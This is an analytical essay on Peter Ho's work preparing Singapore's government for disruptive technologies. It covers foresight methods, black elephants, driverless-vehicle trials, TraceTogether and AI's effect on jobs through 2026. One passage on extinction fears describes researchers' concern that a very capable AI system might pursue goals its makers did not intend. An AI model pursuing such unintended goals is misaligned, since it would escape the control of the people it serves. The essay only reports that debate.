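# Peter Ho on preparing government for disruptive technologies, including AI

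## Who Peter Ho is and how Singapore came to study the future, to 2016

Peter Ho is a retired Singaporean civil servant who has worked since the 1980s on how a government can prepare for events it cannot predict. He led Singapore's Civil Service from 2005 to 2010 and founded the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), a small unit in the Prime Minister's Office. The CSF practises foresight, which is organised thinking about several possible futures. Foresight aims to prepare decision-makers, without claiming to predict what will happen. The work now regularly covers disruptive technologies, including AI, but its methods are older and grew out of defence planning, a financial crisis, a terrorist plot and an epidemic.

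Ho and Teo Chee Hean were 18-year-old infantry officers when Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew summoned them and asked them to give the Navy a try, Teo recalled in *Challenges of Governance in a Complex World* (2017), a speech at the launch of Ho's book. Ho later directed policy at the Ministry of Defence and became Deputy Secretary there. He went on to run both that ministry and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, where he was Permanent Secretary, the most senior official, for six years. He also oversaw national security and intelligence, and set up coordinating bodies for national security, population and climate change, which all cut across ministries. Since retiring in 2010 he has been the CSF's senior advisor.

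### From scenarios to a futures unit

The Ministry of Defence needed long-range planning early because its equipment-buying cycles require it to look 10 to 15 years ahead. As Deputy Secretary in the 1980s, Ho wrote a paper proposing that the ministry borrow scenario planning from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. He describes this in his introduction to the Public Service Division's *Conversations for the Future* (2011), the government's own history of the subject. That book dates the first trials to the late 1980s, while RSIS (2020), a Singapore school of international studies, dates them to the mid-1980s.

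Scenario planning means writing a few contrasting, plausible accounts of the future and testing plans against each. A team starts by interviewing ministers and senior officials to learn what they take for granted. It then collects "driving forces", the trends that bear on the question, and separates those that will hold in every plausible future from those that could turn out very differently. The team builds the scenarios around the uncertain trends, and ministries review their strategies against the results. The government made this review a formal requirement in 1997.

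The government approved the method for long-term policy in 1993, and in 1995 it moved the work to a new Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office. The first national scenarios came out in 1997. The planners had found that senior officials already watched geopolitics and economics closely but paid less attention to national identity, so they made it the subject of the scenarios. "Hotel Singapore" described a rich, cosmopolitan city whose residents felt little more attachment to it than hotel guests would. In "A Home Divided", people identified strongly with their own communities and weakly with the nation.

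Singapore then suffered a series of shocks. The Asian Financial Crisis began in 1997. In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, Singapore announced that it had detained members of Jemaah Islamiyah, a previously unknown terrorist network whose Singaporean members were plotting mass killings at home. In February 2003, three women returning from Hong Kong brought in SARS, a new respiratory disease. It infected 238 people in Singapore and killed 33, and tourism came to a halt.

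Ho concluded that scenario planning could miss surprises because it mostly extended forces that planners could already see. A national exercise also took about two years, with little chance to correct course. He told the Brunswick consultants Carnwath and Pantin that it was a "linear tool", and thought it of little use against "unknown unknowns", the things people do not know that they do not know. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls such a surprise a black swan, an event outside normal expectations that has an extreme impact and that people explain afterwards as though they could have seen it coming.

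That diagnosis fits SARS better than it fits terrorism. According to *The 30-Year History of Singapore's Foresight Planning*, by RSPRC, a research centre at National Taiwan University, the planners were already trying to persuade their audience that terrorism was a likely future when the September 11 attacks happened in 2001. They had seen the danger but had not yet convinced anyone, so a better search would not have helped much. Singapore therefore had two problems, finding dangers and getting officials to believe in them, and its next investment went mostly into the first.

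This was horizon scanning, a routine search for early signs of change that could matter later. Practitioners call these signs weak signals because they are faint and ambiguous at first. After a 2004 workshop with foreign specialists, the government built the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning system, a set of computer tools for searching large amounts of data for anomalies and emerging issues. One of the specialists was John Poindexter, who had run the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme. The system's builders still expected surprises, but hoped to make them rarer and less severe.

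Ho set out the wider argument in April 2008 in *Governance at the Leading Edge*, an essay for ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College. He wrote that much of good governance assumes a predictable and orderly world, and that leaders who carry that assumption into disorder will fail. He wanted officials to probe, look for patterns and act before they had complete information, through "safe-fail" trials small enough that a failure would do limited harm and officials could still learn from it. He accepted that a government that explores will sometimes be less efficient. Eight months later, officials in the Prime Minister's Office began to sketch a "Centre for Strategic Anticipation", which opened in early 2009 as the Centre for Strategic Futures.

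### How the Centre works

The CSF is tiny. Ho described a team of ten in a 2019 interview, GovInsider's *Revealed*, and five years earlier Carnwath and Pantin had counted about a dozen people, including a social worker and a chemist. The CSF sits in the Prime Minister's Office and reports to the Head of Civil Service, so its papers carry more weight than those of ten junior officials elsewhere would. Ho told GovInsider that the team avoids only subjects it knows the government is already looking at, and his three examples of weak signals that year were populism in Western politics, AI and climate change.

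It does not press its conclusions on anyone. Staff describe their position as "tolerated but not embraced", a phrase they took from Shell's scenario team, and Ho said that they never take credit for a policy or strategy. They hold back partly out of good manners and partly because a ministry is more likely to act on an idea that it can present as its own.

The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) calls its method for handling weak signals the Emerging Strategic Issues process. The second volume of its *Conversations for the Future*, published in 2017, describes how the process changed. The first round, in 2009, took six months and produced 50 issues. The second, in 2013, produced 49 but took 18 months because the team consulted agencies much more widely. That was too slow for fast-moving subjects, so the CSF switched to quarterly batches of five to seven issues.

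In its newer form the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff scan publications and interview experts, looking for developments that do not fit current assumptions.
2. They combine scattered findings into a single issue, and talk to the relevant agencies early to check that it matters to them.
3. Agencies rate each issue on strategic impact (how many areas of policy it would affect) and institutional surprise (how far it would catch the government off guard despite existing safeguards).
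4. The CSF commissions a longer study, or "deep dive", of the issues that score high. In one cycle, 40 issues yielded 18 with high scores and nine deep dives.
5. Roundtables and workshops turn the findings into options. If an issue falls largely to one agency, the CSF may simply hand over the material.

In the early rounds, issues that senior officials voted down had also been kept under watch, on the reasoning that a low vote might reveal a blind spot. Automation was one signal that led to further research. The CSF commissioned a deep dive into its effect on jobs, and the Ministry of Manpower's futures unit, set up in 2013, produced a study of the subject with the CSF.

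In the first two rounds, senior officials had also ranked issues by likelihood, a third measure that the later ratings omit. There is a case for dropping it, since nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of a very rare event, but without it an alarming, far-fetched story can score higher than a dull, probable one.

The Centre for Strategic Futures' claim that this process spots black swans is also odd, because an issue on a list is no longer an unknown unknown. The claim makes more sense if, as Carnwath and Pantin read Taleb, a black swan depends on who is looking, because one group may notice a clue that another misses. On this reading, the CSF's job is to find people who already see something that the Singapore government does not, which explains why it rates institutional surprise and puts so much effort into outside contacts.

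### Complex systems and wicked problems

Ho argues that surprises will keep coming, however good the search, because of complexity, which he distinguishes from complication. In a speech that the Centre for Strategic Futures (2025) published, he used a jet engine as an example of something complicated. Building one takes great expertise, but the engine follows known physical laws, and the same input gives the same result each time. The climate is complex because warming sets off feedback loops that alter weather, ocean currents, disease, harvests, migration and political stability, and these act on one another.

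A complex system consists of many interacting parts whose overall behaviour nobody can work out from the parts alone, a property called emergence. Ho (2019), in *Governance in Complexity*, applied the idea to cities. Even a planner who knew how every resident dealt with every other could not usually predict what the city would do. Cause and effect also run in circles. Good infrastructure may make a city rich, and being rich may let it build good infrastructure, so a ministry that assumes that cause runs only one way will misjudge its own policies.

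Complex systems produce wicked problems, a term that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973. The people affected by a wicked problem disagree about what the problem is, so they cannot agree on a solution, and solving one part tends to create trouble elsewhere. Ho's usual examples are climate change, ageing populations and terrorism. The important feature for government is that such a problem spans more than one agency. Ho (2015) argued in *The Life of Complex Cities* that dividing a large system into ministries and departments makes it easier to manage, but leaves each one responsible for part of a problem that none can handle alone.

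His remedy is what Singapore calls the Whole-of-Government approach, in which agencies share information and give up some of their own priorities. The model was the response to Jemaah Islamiyah, in which security agencies made the arrests and Muslim religious teachers counselled detainees and their families. Ho explained in a 2012 speech, published by the Atlantic Council as *Governments Must Thrive in Complex World*, that it takes a network to fight a network. He acknowledged that agencies instinctively defend their territory, and told an audience in 2017 that leaders often have to nag.

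The contrast between engine and climate is useful but slightly too simple. Scientists can say a good deal about the direction of warming even if they cannot foresee its political effects. Ho (2016) made a similar point in *Society at Risk* when he observed that most disasters are not black swans, because scientists can now estimate the probability of many storms, epidemics and other disruptions. Complexity does not explain why governments often fail to prepare for those too.

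### Why governments ignore warnings

Part of the explanation is bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for decisions made with imperfect information and limited time. Ho applied it to hierarchies in an essay for *Foresight*, the Centre for Strategic Futures' tenth-anniversary publication. Information flows up to one person at the top, who cannot absorb it all and settles for a course that is acceptable but not the best, which Simon called "satisficing". That person has to divide their attention between a warning about something 15 years away and everything due this week.

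Ho also blames hyperbolic discounting, by which he means giving too much weight to present costs and too little to future risks. (Economists use the term more strictly, for people who discount the near future steeply and the distant future gently, and so keep putting off what they had planned to do.) Politics makes the habit worse, because today's leaders bear the cost of preparing, the benefit may come after they leave office, and voters give no credit for a crisis that never happened. The Public Service Division's history notes that planners also have reason to soften their message, since officials who describe a radically different future risk being seen as subversive or out of touch.

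When these habits meet a large and obvious danger, the result is what Ho calls a black elephant, a cross between a black swan and the elephant in the room. Everyone can see the problem, nobody wants to deal with it, and when it becomes a crisis they all act surprised. He gave MERS, another respiratory disease, as an example. Doctors had known of it since 2012 and health authorities were on alert, yet when it reached South Korea in 2015 the government responded slowly and communicated badly. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 36.

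Brexit was another of his examples. Yong (2017), in *Hunting Black Swans & Taming Black Elephants*, reported Ho's complaint that the British Treasury had made no plans for a vote to leave the European Union, although polls showed a close race. Only the Bank of England had a plan, and Ho guessed that this was because its governor, who was not British, could look at the matter without emotion. A simpler explanation is that central banks routinely prepare for market shocks.

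Ho did not coin the term "black elephant", though he often gets the credit. GovInsider presented it as his theory, and Teo said Ho had adapted it from the black swan. According to the CSF, the futurist Vinay Gupta introduced the idea to the unit at its 2015 conference. A footnote in the CSF's account adds that the columnist Thomas Friedman had attributed it to Adam Sweidan in the *New York Times* in November 2014. It is unclear whether Gupta or Sweidan used it first, but the phrase was in print two years before Ho's *Society at Risk* speech, where he introduced it as a new member of his "menagerie". Ho had called climate change a potential black swan in his 2008 essay, but by 2019 it was his stock example of a black elephant, which is surely the better label.

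One weakness of the idea is that almost any disaster looks obvious afterwards, which Ho called "retrospective coherence" in his 2012 speech. The idea fits MERS and Brexit, where the warnings were public beforehand. It is less convincing for the Ebola epidemic of 2014, another of his cases, which grew from a small outbreak in Guinea. Governments also don't always neglect risks out of timidity. The Public Service Division's planners gave the example of an asteroid large enough to destroy the earth, which is a real risk but would cost too much to prepare for.

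To counter all this, Ho recommends a deliberately small group of people with time to think about the distant future and no daily business to distract them. He argued in 2012 and again in 2016 that a government that has cut every spare post for efficiency will have nobody to do this work. He told GovInsider that a larger Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) could study more problems and that the temptation to expand is real, but "the danger is it becomes very much part of the bureaucracy" and loses its freedom. The CSF could also lose that freedom by working more closely with policymakers. In 2015 it moved into the new Strategy Group, which coordinates policy for the Prime Minister's Office. By the CSF's own account, the move made it easier to turn its work into policy but also made its staff more sensitive to the concerns of the day, from which it is supposed to keep some distance.

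## Government's role in new technology, and public trust, 2017 to early 2018

In April and May 2017 Ho gave four public lectures that introduced a general audience to his views on technology, which until then mostly civil servants had heard. The Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, hosted the talks as its IPS-Nathan Lectures, and about 300 people came to each, according to the institute's own summary, Yu (2017), in *2016/17 IPS-Nathan Lectures*. The first lecture covered complexity and black elephants. Ho discussed technology mainly in the second, on 19 April.

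In *The Challenges of Governance in a Complex World*, the book of his lectures, Ho borrowed from the journalist Thomas Friedman the idea that technology, globalisation and climate change are all accelerating and affecting one another. He expected governments to face bigger shocks more often, with less time to work out the causes. He also expected new technologies to "disrupt, massively". Since no government can prevent every disruption, he wanted each to keep reserves, including money and technical staff. During SARS, such staff at Singapore's defence laboratories built a contact-tracing system and an infrared fever scanner within weeks.

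### What Ho imagined, and who should build it

The lecture then turned to Smart Nation, the national programme, begun in 2014, for using digital technology in public services and daily life. In *A Smart Nation limited only by imagination*, Ho (2017) saw convenience as a smaller part of the programme than combining technologies with new policies to deal with problems such as congestion and ageing. He asked his audience to picture robots that arranged meetings and did research at the office, and others that cooked at home and ordered groceries for delivery by drone. He also imagined that every housing block would have a healthcare pod to diagnose illness and dispense medicine, which would help elderly residents who found it hard to reach a clinic. He gave no dates and was using these examples to illustrate an attitude, so there is little point in judging whether they were right.

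Yu, summarising the fourth lecture, mentions a charter city, which would extend Singapore beyond its borders, and a future that embraced virtual reality. In *Governance of a City-State*, Ho also proposed a "free data port", where data centres in Singapore could hold foreign data under the laws of the country it came from. He pointed to Estonia, which lets foreigners become "e-residents" and set up companies there without moving. He worried that 3D printing might shrink the shipping trade on which Singapore's position as a hub depends.

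Ho doubted that the government could invent much of this itself. It "may not be structured to reach this level of imagination", he said, and start-ups would probably do better. He thought too much control from above would kill the spirit of innovation. He wanted the state to fund incentives, regulate flexibly, organise trials in real settings and perhaps insure some of those trials.

Ho took part of his reasoning from Clayton Christensen, the business scholar and author of *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Christensen argued that successful organisations eventually fail because they cannot bring themselves to change a formula that works. His remedy was a small, self-contained unit allowed to experiment, so that the organisation could copy its successes and contain its failures. In *Imagining endless possible futures* (2017), the excerpt published by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, Ho recalled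 Christensen telling him that the same principles probably applied to governments. His examples were DARPA, the Pentagon research agency behind the internet, and the Future Systems Directorate, which Singapore's Ministry of Defence had set up about 20 years earlier, knowing it would cause friction.

These examples partly undercut his doubts about government, because both are state bodies. State bodies also sponsored the underground ammunition store and the Jurong Rock Caverns, which he praised as radical experiments in the same lecture. Governments can evidently be bold when they know what they need and will be the main customer. They are probably worse at inventing consumer services, and his argument is more convincing if limited to those.

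Ho's insurance idea also needs more work. State insurance would let a small firm run a trial that could otherwise bankrupt it. But it would move the cost of a bad trial to taxpayers and give the firm less reason to be careful.

### The sandbox and the one-north pilot

Ho's model for flexible regulation was the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which firms may test products that might not comply with existing rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, had opened one for financial technology companies in 2016. Under its guidelines from November of that year, a firm proposes a test with clear limits, such as the number and type of customers. If the authority agrees, it relaxes particular requirements, such as those on minimum capital or the firm's track record, for a fixed period. It does not relax the rules on money laundering,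 customer confidentiality or the handling of customers' money. When the period ends, the firm must meet the full rules or stop, unless the authority grants an extension.

Ho quoted the authority's aim that experiments that fail should do so "safely and cheaply within controlled boundaries". This is achievable in finance, where a regulator can cap losses in advance and a firm can compensate its customers.

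His other example, driverless cars, was harder because road trials put at risk pedestrians who never agreed to take part, and a refund cannot undo an injury. Companies were testing the cars and related road equipment at one-north, a business and research district. He said that if the pilot succeeded, the programme might spread to the national transport system, relieve congestion and get people to their destinations faster and more safely. Parliament had changed the road traffic law in February 2017 to give such trials their own sandbox.

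The trials were already several years old when Ho spoke. In *Speech by Louis Chua on accelerating autonomous vehicle rollout*, Chua (2026), an opposition MP, dated the research and small-scale testing to at least 2013, with early work at one-north by nuTonomy, an MIT spin-off. A second one-north trial began in 2014, and in 2015 the transport ministry signed agreements to extend testing to the port operator PSA and the resort island of Sentosa. Ten years later, the government was setting up a committee to study how to bring the vehicles into general use.

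### Driverless transport in late 2026

Driverless vehicles now carry the public in Singapore, but on a very small scale and mostly in Punggol, a residential district, rather than at one-north. Grab, a ride-hailing company, tested its shuttles in Punggol over more than 25,000 km before they opened to the public on 1 April 2026, according to *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026) by the Land Transport Authority (LTA). The LTA published its first quarterly report on the vehicles on 4 December. Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) gives the main figures as 30 approved vehicles, 24 of which carry passengers, and 35,600 rides in nine months. That is about 130 rides a day, far too few to affect congestion.

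One-north was due to get driverless buses this year under an LTA plan to run six 16-seat vehicles on two public routes, service 191 at one-north and service 400 at Marina Bay. The LTA dropped the plan in October and is looking first at simpler uses such as employee shuttles, according to AsiaOne's *LTA drops plan to trial driverless buses on 2 SBS Transit routes* (2026). It said only that public bus services were "more complex". Part of the difficulty may be that bus drivers do much more than drive. Yeo (2026), in *Speech on Parliamentary Motion on An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition*, told Parliament that drivers had put driving at about 20% of their work, with the rest mostly looking after passengers, such as helping elderly people board and calming disputes.

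The safety record is good so far but limited. Wong (2026) reported "zero accidents" in *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, but this must exclude minor accidents, because a vehicle run by the transport company ComfortDelGro hit a road divider on 17 January. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) explains in *LTA Media Statement on Incident at Edgedale Plains on 17 January 2026* (2026) that the vehicle changed lanes to avoid an object that was not on the road, and the safety officer on board then intervened. A simulation suggested that the vehicle would probably have been fine without the intervention. Xinhua counted seven later incidents, four of them since the start of October, and the LTA cleared the vehicles of fault in two. None of the incidents on the roads has caused an injury.

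That last fact is only weak evidence that the vehicles are safe. By a standard rule of thumb, if nothing has gone wrong over a certain distance, the highest rate consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by that distance. For 189,300 km, this is one injury every 63,000 km. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would cover that in about four years, and few drivers injure people nearly that often. The vehicles may be much safer than this, but they have not yet driven far enough to show it, and all their driving has been with safety staff on board.

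The most worrying incident came on 5 November, when a Grab vehicle testing a new route in Punggol turned left at a green light as a girl stepped into the road. Chen's *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (2026) reports that, according to preliminary data from the Land Transport Authority (LTA), the vehicle had been tracking her and began to brake and steer away before the safety operator took over. The LTA told Grab to stop testing at such junctions while it investigated. CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) found that residents were concerned but open to the trials continuing. The LTA's *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* (2026) reports that 99% of about 900 riders surveyed in July said they had felt safe, but these were people who had chosen to ride, not pedestrians like the girl.

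Ho was right that developers need to test driverless vehicles in real surroundings, since a closed track cannot fully reproduce important events such as a child stepping off a kerb. The flexible rules he emphasised look less important in hindsight. Singapore has had such rules for these vehicles since 2017 and progress has still been slow, which suggests that the main obstacles were the technology and the difficulty of showing that it is safe.

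### Privacy and surveillance

Ho also expected political trouble. He called it a misconception that anyone could have "absolute privacy and absolute security" while surrounded by networked sensors. Connected devices could reveal who people were and how they lived, and others could misuse that information. He described a fear that governments would use the technology for mass surveillance, which he thought was "perhaps irrational in some countries and rational in others". He said the fear was misplaced in Singapore and that political leaders had to convince people of this. They could do so, he said, only if people trusted them.

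The first of these points weakens the second. If nobody can fully secure the data, a citizen who worries about what the state might do with it is not confused about the technology. Ho said leaders should explain how they would manage the risks, but he relied mainly on persuasion. A sceptic would want a law limiting what officials could do with the data.

In the third lecture, *The Paradox of Singapore and the Dialectic of Governance*, Ho (2017) argued that governments must change their relationship with the public, moving from delivering "government to you" towards "government with you". He returned to the subject nine months later.

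### The 2018 speech on trust

In a conference speech on 6 February 2018, *The Evolution of Public Trust in Singapore and the Impact of Technology*, Ho (2018) distinguished people's trust in the government from their trust in one another. He said both depend on psychology as well as performance, because people favour views they already hold and bad news affects them more than good news does. He gave the example of Singapore's railway, where anger over faults persisted even though the operator and the Land Transport Authority were plainly working to fix them.

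Ho argued that trust matters because people who trust a government comply with its rules more readily and accept "bitter medicine" in a crisis. His main evidence was SARS, when Singapore's leaders told the public what they did not know as well as what they knew, and avoided false assurances. He contrasted this with the United States in 2014, when two doctors broke quarantine after contact with Ebola patients and a nurse sued the governor of New Jersey over her quarantine. The comparison is weak because the American example rests on three people, and a lawsuit may show confidence in the courts. Ho also wondered whether Singapore would do as well if SARS arrived in the age of social media.

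He also cited the 2018 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey in which only five of 28 countries scored high enough to count as trusting their governments: Singapore, India, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and China. Such figures may overstate trust in countries where criticising the government is risky, since people there may be reluctant to do so to a pollster.

Ho then discussed a theory that technology was changing the direction of trust. People had once placed their trust upwards, in officials and experts, but were now also placing it sideways, in friends, strangers with similar opinions, and "even to programmes, algorithms and bots". Algorithms already chose what people read and bought, and the head of the software company Salesforce said he consulted an AI system called Einstein in management meetings. Ho thought this "distributed trust" might help explain the appeal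 of cryptocurrencies and online ratings, and the speed of the #MeToo movement. He acknowledged that technology could also strengthen central control, as in China's plan to score the trustworthiness of its citizens.

This is Ho's most direct treatment of AI from the period, and it conflates different kinds of trust. Someone who lets an app choose a restaurant has not given it the kind of authority a government has in an epidemic. Trust in algorithms is also not very distributed when a few large companies run most of them. It may just have moved from one set of powerful institutions to another.

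Ho concluded that governments should act firmly against people who deliberately spread falsehoods, and that they should become less hierarchical and consult more. He saw that falsehoods would be difficult to counter because people will believe an official correction only if they already trust the officials. Singapore still chose to act against falsehoods, and in 2019 Parliament passed a law that lets ministers order corrections to online statements they judge to be false.

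### TraceTogether

COVID-19 tested his account of trust. In March 2020 the government released TraceTogether, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which users had been near one another. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Smart Nation, said in June that the data would be used only for contact tracing, and the app's privacy statement said the same. On 4 January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. They had already sought it in a murder case.

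Balakrishnan told Parliament the next day that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance. In February he took full responsibility and disclosed that he had learned of the mistake in October, more than two months before the public did. Parliament then passed an urgent law that restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The law set a penalty of up to two years in prison for misuse.

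Ho had praised the leaders of 2003 for avoiding false assurances. Balakrishnan gave one, apparently by accident, and the government was slow to correct it. People did not abandon the app in large numbers, but that is weak evidence of trust, because the government had already announced that it would make TraceTogether compulsory for entry to many public places. The episode fell far short of mass surveillance. Still, people who had feared that the state would collect data for one purpose and use it for another were right. Persuasion could not have answered that fear, because the minister doing the persuading was wrong about the law. Parliament's restrictions were a firmer safeguard, though they still allowed the police more than the original promise had.

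## AI, hype and jobs, 2018 to 2019

Less than five months after his speech on trust, Ho spoke about AI to a military audience at the Singapore Defence Technology Summit. He began by saying that predicting what a technology will do is a "hazardous undertaking", and then talked mostly about weapons that needed hardly any advanced technology. Ho (2018) argued in *Remarks by Mr Peter Ho, Senior Advisor, Centre for Strategic Futures* that an imaginative use of a technology may matter more than the technology itself.

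Ho thought the weaker side in a conflict had the most reason to be inventive, and he gave two recent examples. Earlier that year, rebels in Syria had attacked two Russian bases with a swarm of crude, home-made drones. Ho took this as a sign that a non-state group could use an advanced military idea before governments did. In Gaza, people had been using the wind to send kites with burning tails, and balloons trailing fuel-soaked cloth, into Israel. Citing the *Financial Times*, Ho said these had burnt about 7,000 acres of farmland.

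This explains why strong powers get surprised, but not who wins. The fires were costly, yet they did not change the military balance between Israel and Gaza, and Ho did not say what damage the drones had done. He also chose only cases in which the idea worked. An older case was Shaka, the Zulu king who replaced the throwing spear with a short stabbing spear and conquered a huge territory, but he also gave his men bigger shields and trained them to fight at close quarters. Still, the practical advice is sound. Defence planners who watch only the most advanced weapons will miss the cheap ones, and a government can understand an AI system's capabilities without knowing how people will use it.

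### Amara's law

Ho then turned to AI, which he said had been around for "a couple of decades" (though researchers had named the field in 1956) and had often disappointed those who rushed into it. Now it was moving fast. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself the game, beat AlphaGo.

Ho relied on Amara's law to anticipate what would come next. This is the idea that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In the usual course of events, he said, an invention appears and people get wildly excited about its possibilities and dangers. Little seems to happen for several years, so sceptics say it was all hype. Around then the technology becomes common and disruptive. He advised his audience to be "wary of the initial hype but wary too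 of the later scepticism".

Ho was right about AI's direction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached the general public in late 2022, and an official who had dismissed AI in 2018 would have been badly unprepared.

But Ho's advice included no date and no way to tell when the time had come. Amara's law, which he called "empirical", is closer to a proverb because it does not specify how long the short run lasts. In 2018 an official could have taken AlphaGo as the start of the hype or as the end of the disappointment. The sceptics are also sometimes right, since some technologies disappoint people and never recover. Because advice to distrust both camps can hardly turn out wrong, a minister cannot use it to decide when to spend money. To make it usable, a government would have to choose signs in advance, such as the share of firms that use AI or the share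 that hire fewer people because of AI.

### The 2015 letter and the risk of extinction

Ho's example of excitement about dangers was an open letter of January 2015, signed by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and many AI researchers. He correctly said that it called for research on AI's effects on society. He also said that it expressed concern that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, but it contains no such statement. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming any. It calls for AI systems that "do what we want them to do", and covers benefits at greater length, including a possible end to disease and poverty.

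Ho may have been thinking of the people who signed the open letter. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that its three founders had signed, as had Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both warned that AI might destroy humanity. The letter's wording was mild enough that Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and a prominent critic of such warnings, signed too.

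Ho then said that "in the fevered imagination of some" AI could bring killer robots and Skynet, the self-aware network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The phrase is odd in a speech that praised imagination and had just described home-made drones attacking military bases. A weapon can choose its own targets without being self-aware. Researchers who worry about extinction generally fear that a very capable system will pursue a goal its makers did not intend, which would not require it to hate people. A joke about Skynet does not address that concern. Ho also applied Amara's law to dangers as well as possibilities, so if the law holds, people will eventually underestimate the dangers.

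In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call. As of late 2026, researchers still disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Some who work at the leading AI companies consider it a serious possibility, while others in the field think it remote or a distraction from harms AI already causes. Ho's 2018 remarks do not show where he would stand, because he made fun of one version of the fear and gave no estimate of the risk.

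### Ho on AI and jobs

Ho was more specific about a nearer danger, AI's effect on jobs and society. In his 2019 interview with GovInsider, he said the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) had been debating it for some years. He said people mostly see technology as a source of economic opportunity, but should look for the downsides as well. He thought this seemed obvious in hindsight, yet governments around the world had only just begun to study how AI would affect jobs and their economic models.

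His complaint also applied to his own lecture two years earlier, in which he imagined robots that arranged meetings and did research but said nothing about the office workers who did that work for a living. According to Yu, someone in the audience asked that day about technology making inequality worse, but Yu did not record Ho's answer.

Singapore's later record partly supports the complaint, because the government invested in AI for several years before it began to publish figures on how AI was affecting jobs. In *Response Speech at Motion An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition*, the manpower minister, Tan See Leng, said the first national AI strategy, in 2019, led to projects in education, healthcare, logistics, security and municipal services. The second, in 2023, came with plans to invest more than S$1 billion in computing power, talent and industry. The Ministry of Manpower's first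 survey of how AI was affecting firms and their workers appeared on 30 April 2026. But the CSF and the ministry had studied automation years earlier, and Tan said the state had spent over S$10 billion on workforce programmes in five years.

### The debate on jobless growth

A week after the survey came out, Parliament debated a motion calling for "An AI Transition with No Jobless Growth". Ng Chee Meng, who leads the National Trades Union Congress, proposed it on 5 May. Mothership's *Govt won't leave impact of AI disruption up to chance* (2026) reports that MPs from both the ruling People's Action Party and the opposition Workers' Party supported it.

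In *Speech Parliamentary Motion on An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition*, the union leader and MP Patrick Tay (2026) explained that jobless growth need not mean mass unemployment. The economy may grow while people in the middle gain little, because there are fewer vacancies and wages stall. He noted that the Economic Development Board, which seeks investment, expected its latest projects to create 15,700 jobs, the lowest figure in at least 20 years, although it had attracted more investment than the year before. That is weak evidence about AI, since a highly automated factory employs few people whether or not it uses AI. Tay argued more convincingly that earlier automation mostly affected rank-and-file workers, but AI can do much of what professionals and managers do. Public support for people who lose their jobs, he added, was not designed for this group. Singapore pays some jobseekers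 for up to six months, but only if they earned S$5,000 a month or less. Tay said this covers under 20% of resident professionals, managers and executives. Tan agreed to study a higher limit.

The parties disagreed about what else to do. Gerald Giam of the Workers' Party proposed giving every citizen S$500 from a fund paid for by companies that profit from AI. His colleague Andre Low proposed redundancy insurance. Tan replied that both ideas rested on a "pessimistic premise" and treated Singaporeans as passive passengers. He preferred to spend the money on training. Both MPs rejected his criticism, according to Mothership's *WP MPs' proposals for AI disruption payouts are 'pessimistic'* (2026).

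Training is probably the better use of public money if people who lose work to AI will find comparable jobs reasonably soon. Otherwise, it will prepare them for jobs that do not exist. Nobody knows which will happen, and Tan himself said that the effect on jobs would grow as more firms adopted AI. Under Ho's method of scenario planning, officials prepare for plausible futures that they would rather not think about, so pessimism is no reason to reject a plan, and insurance is a normal way to prepare for a loss that may never happen.

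### What AI has done to jobs so far

The Ministry of Manpower reported in its survey, *Inaugural Release of Report on Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms*, that 71.5% of firms had not begun to use AI and that it saw no sign of significant job displacement. Among firms using or piloting AI, 6.2% had cut staff because of it, 8.5% had hired fewer people and 18.9% had redesigned jobs, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore retrenchments rise to 3,830 in 1Q2026 as restructuring hits degree holders* (2026). These figures imply that fewer than 2% of all firms in Singapore had cut staff because of AI.

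These are percentages of firms, not workers, so a bank that cuts a thousand posts counts the same as a shop that cuts one. Big employers are also far more likely to use AI. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written answer to PQ on breakdown of AI adopting firms* (2026) puts adoption at 76.4% among firms with more than 500 employees and 27.2% among those with fewer than 200.

Reduced hiring is also easy to overlook, because layoff counts do not include people who were never hired. It is likely to affect young people most. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in October that new recruits often do the routine work that AI will replace, and that they learn from doing it. Devaraj (2026), in *S'pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*, reports that Wong asked employers not to let automation remove that chance to learn. In 2017, Ho had imagined giving robots research and administration, which are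 examples of such routine work.

Singapore recorded 3,830 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026, and the ministry attributed 74% of them to reorganisation or restructuring. According to People Matters, a human resources publication, the government says firms usually introduce automation as part of a wider restructuring, which makes it hard to tell how many jobs AI itself has eliminated.

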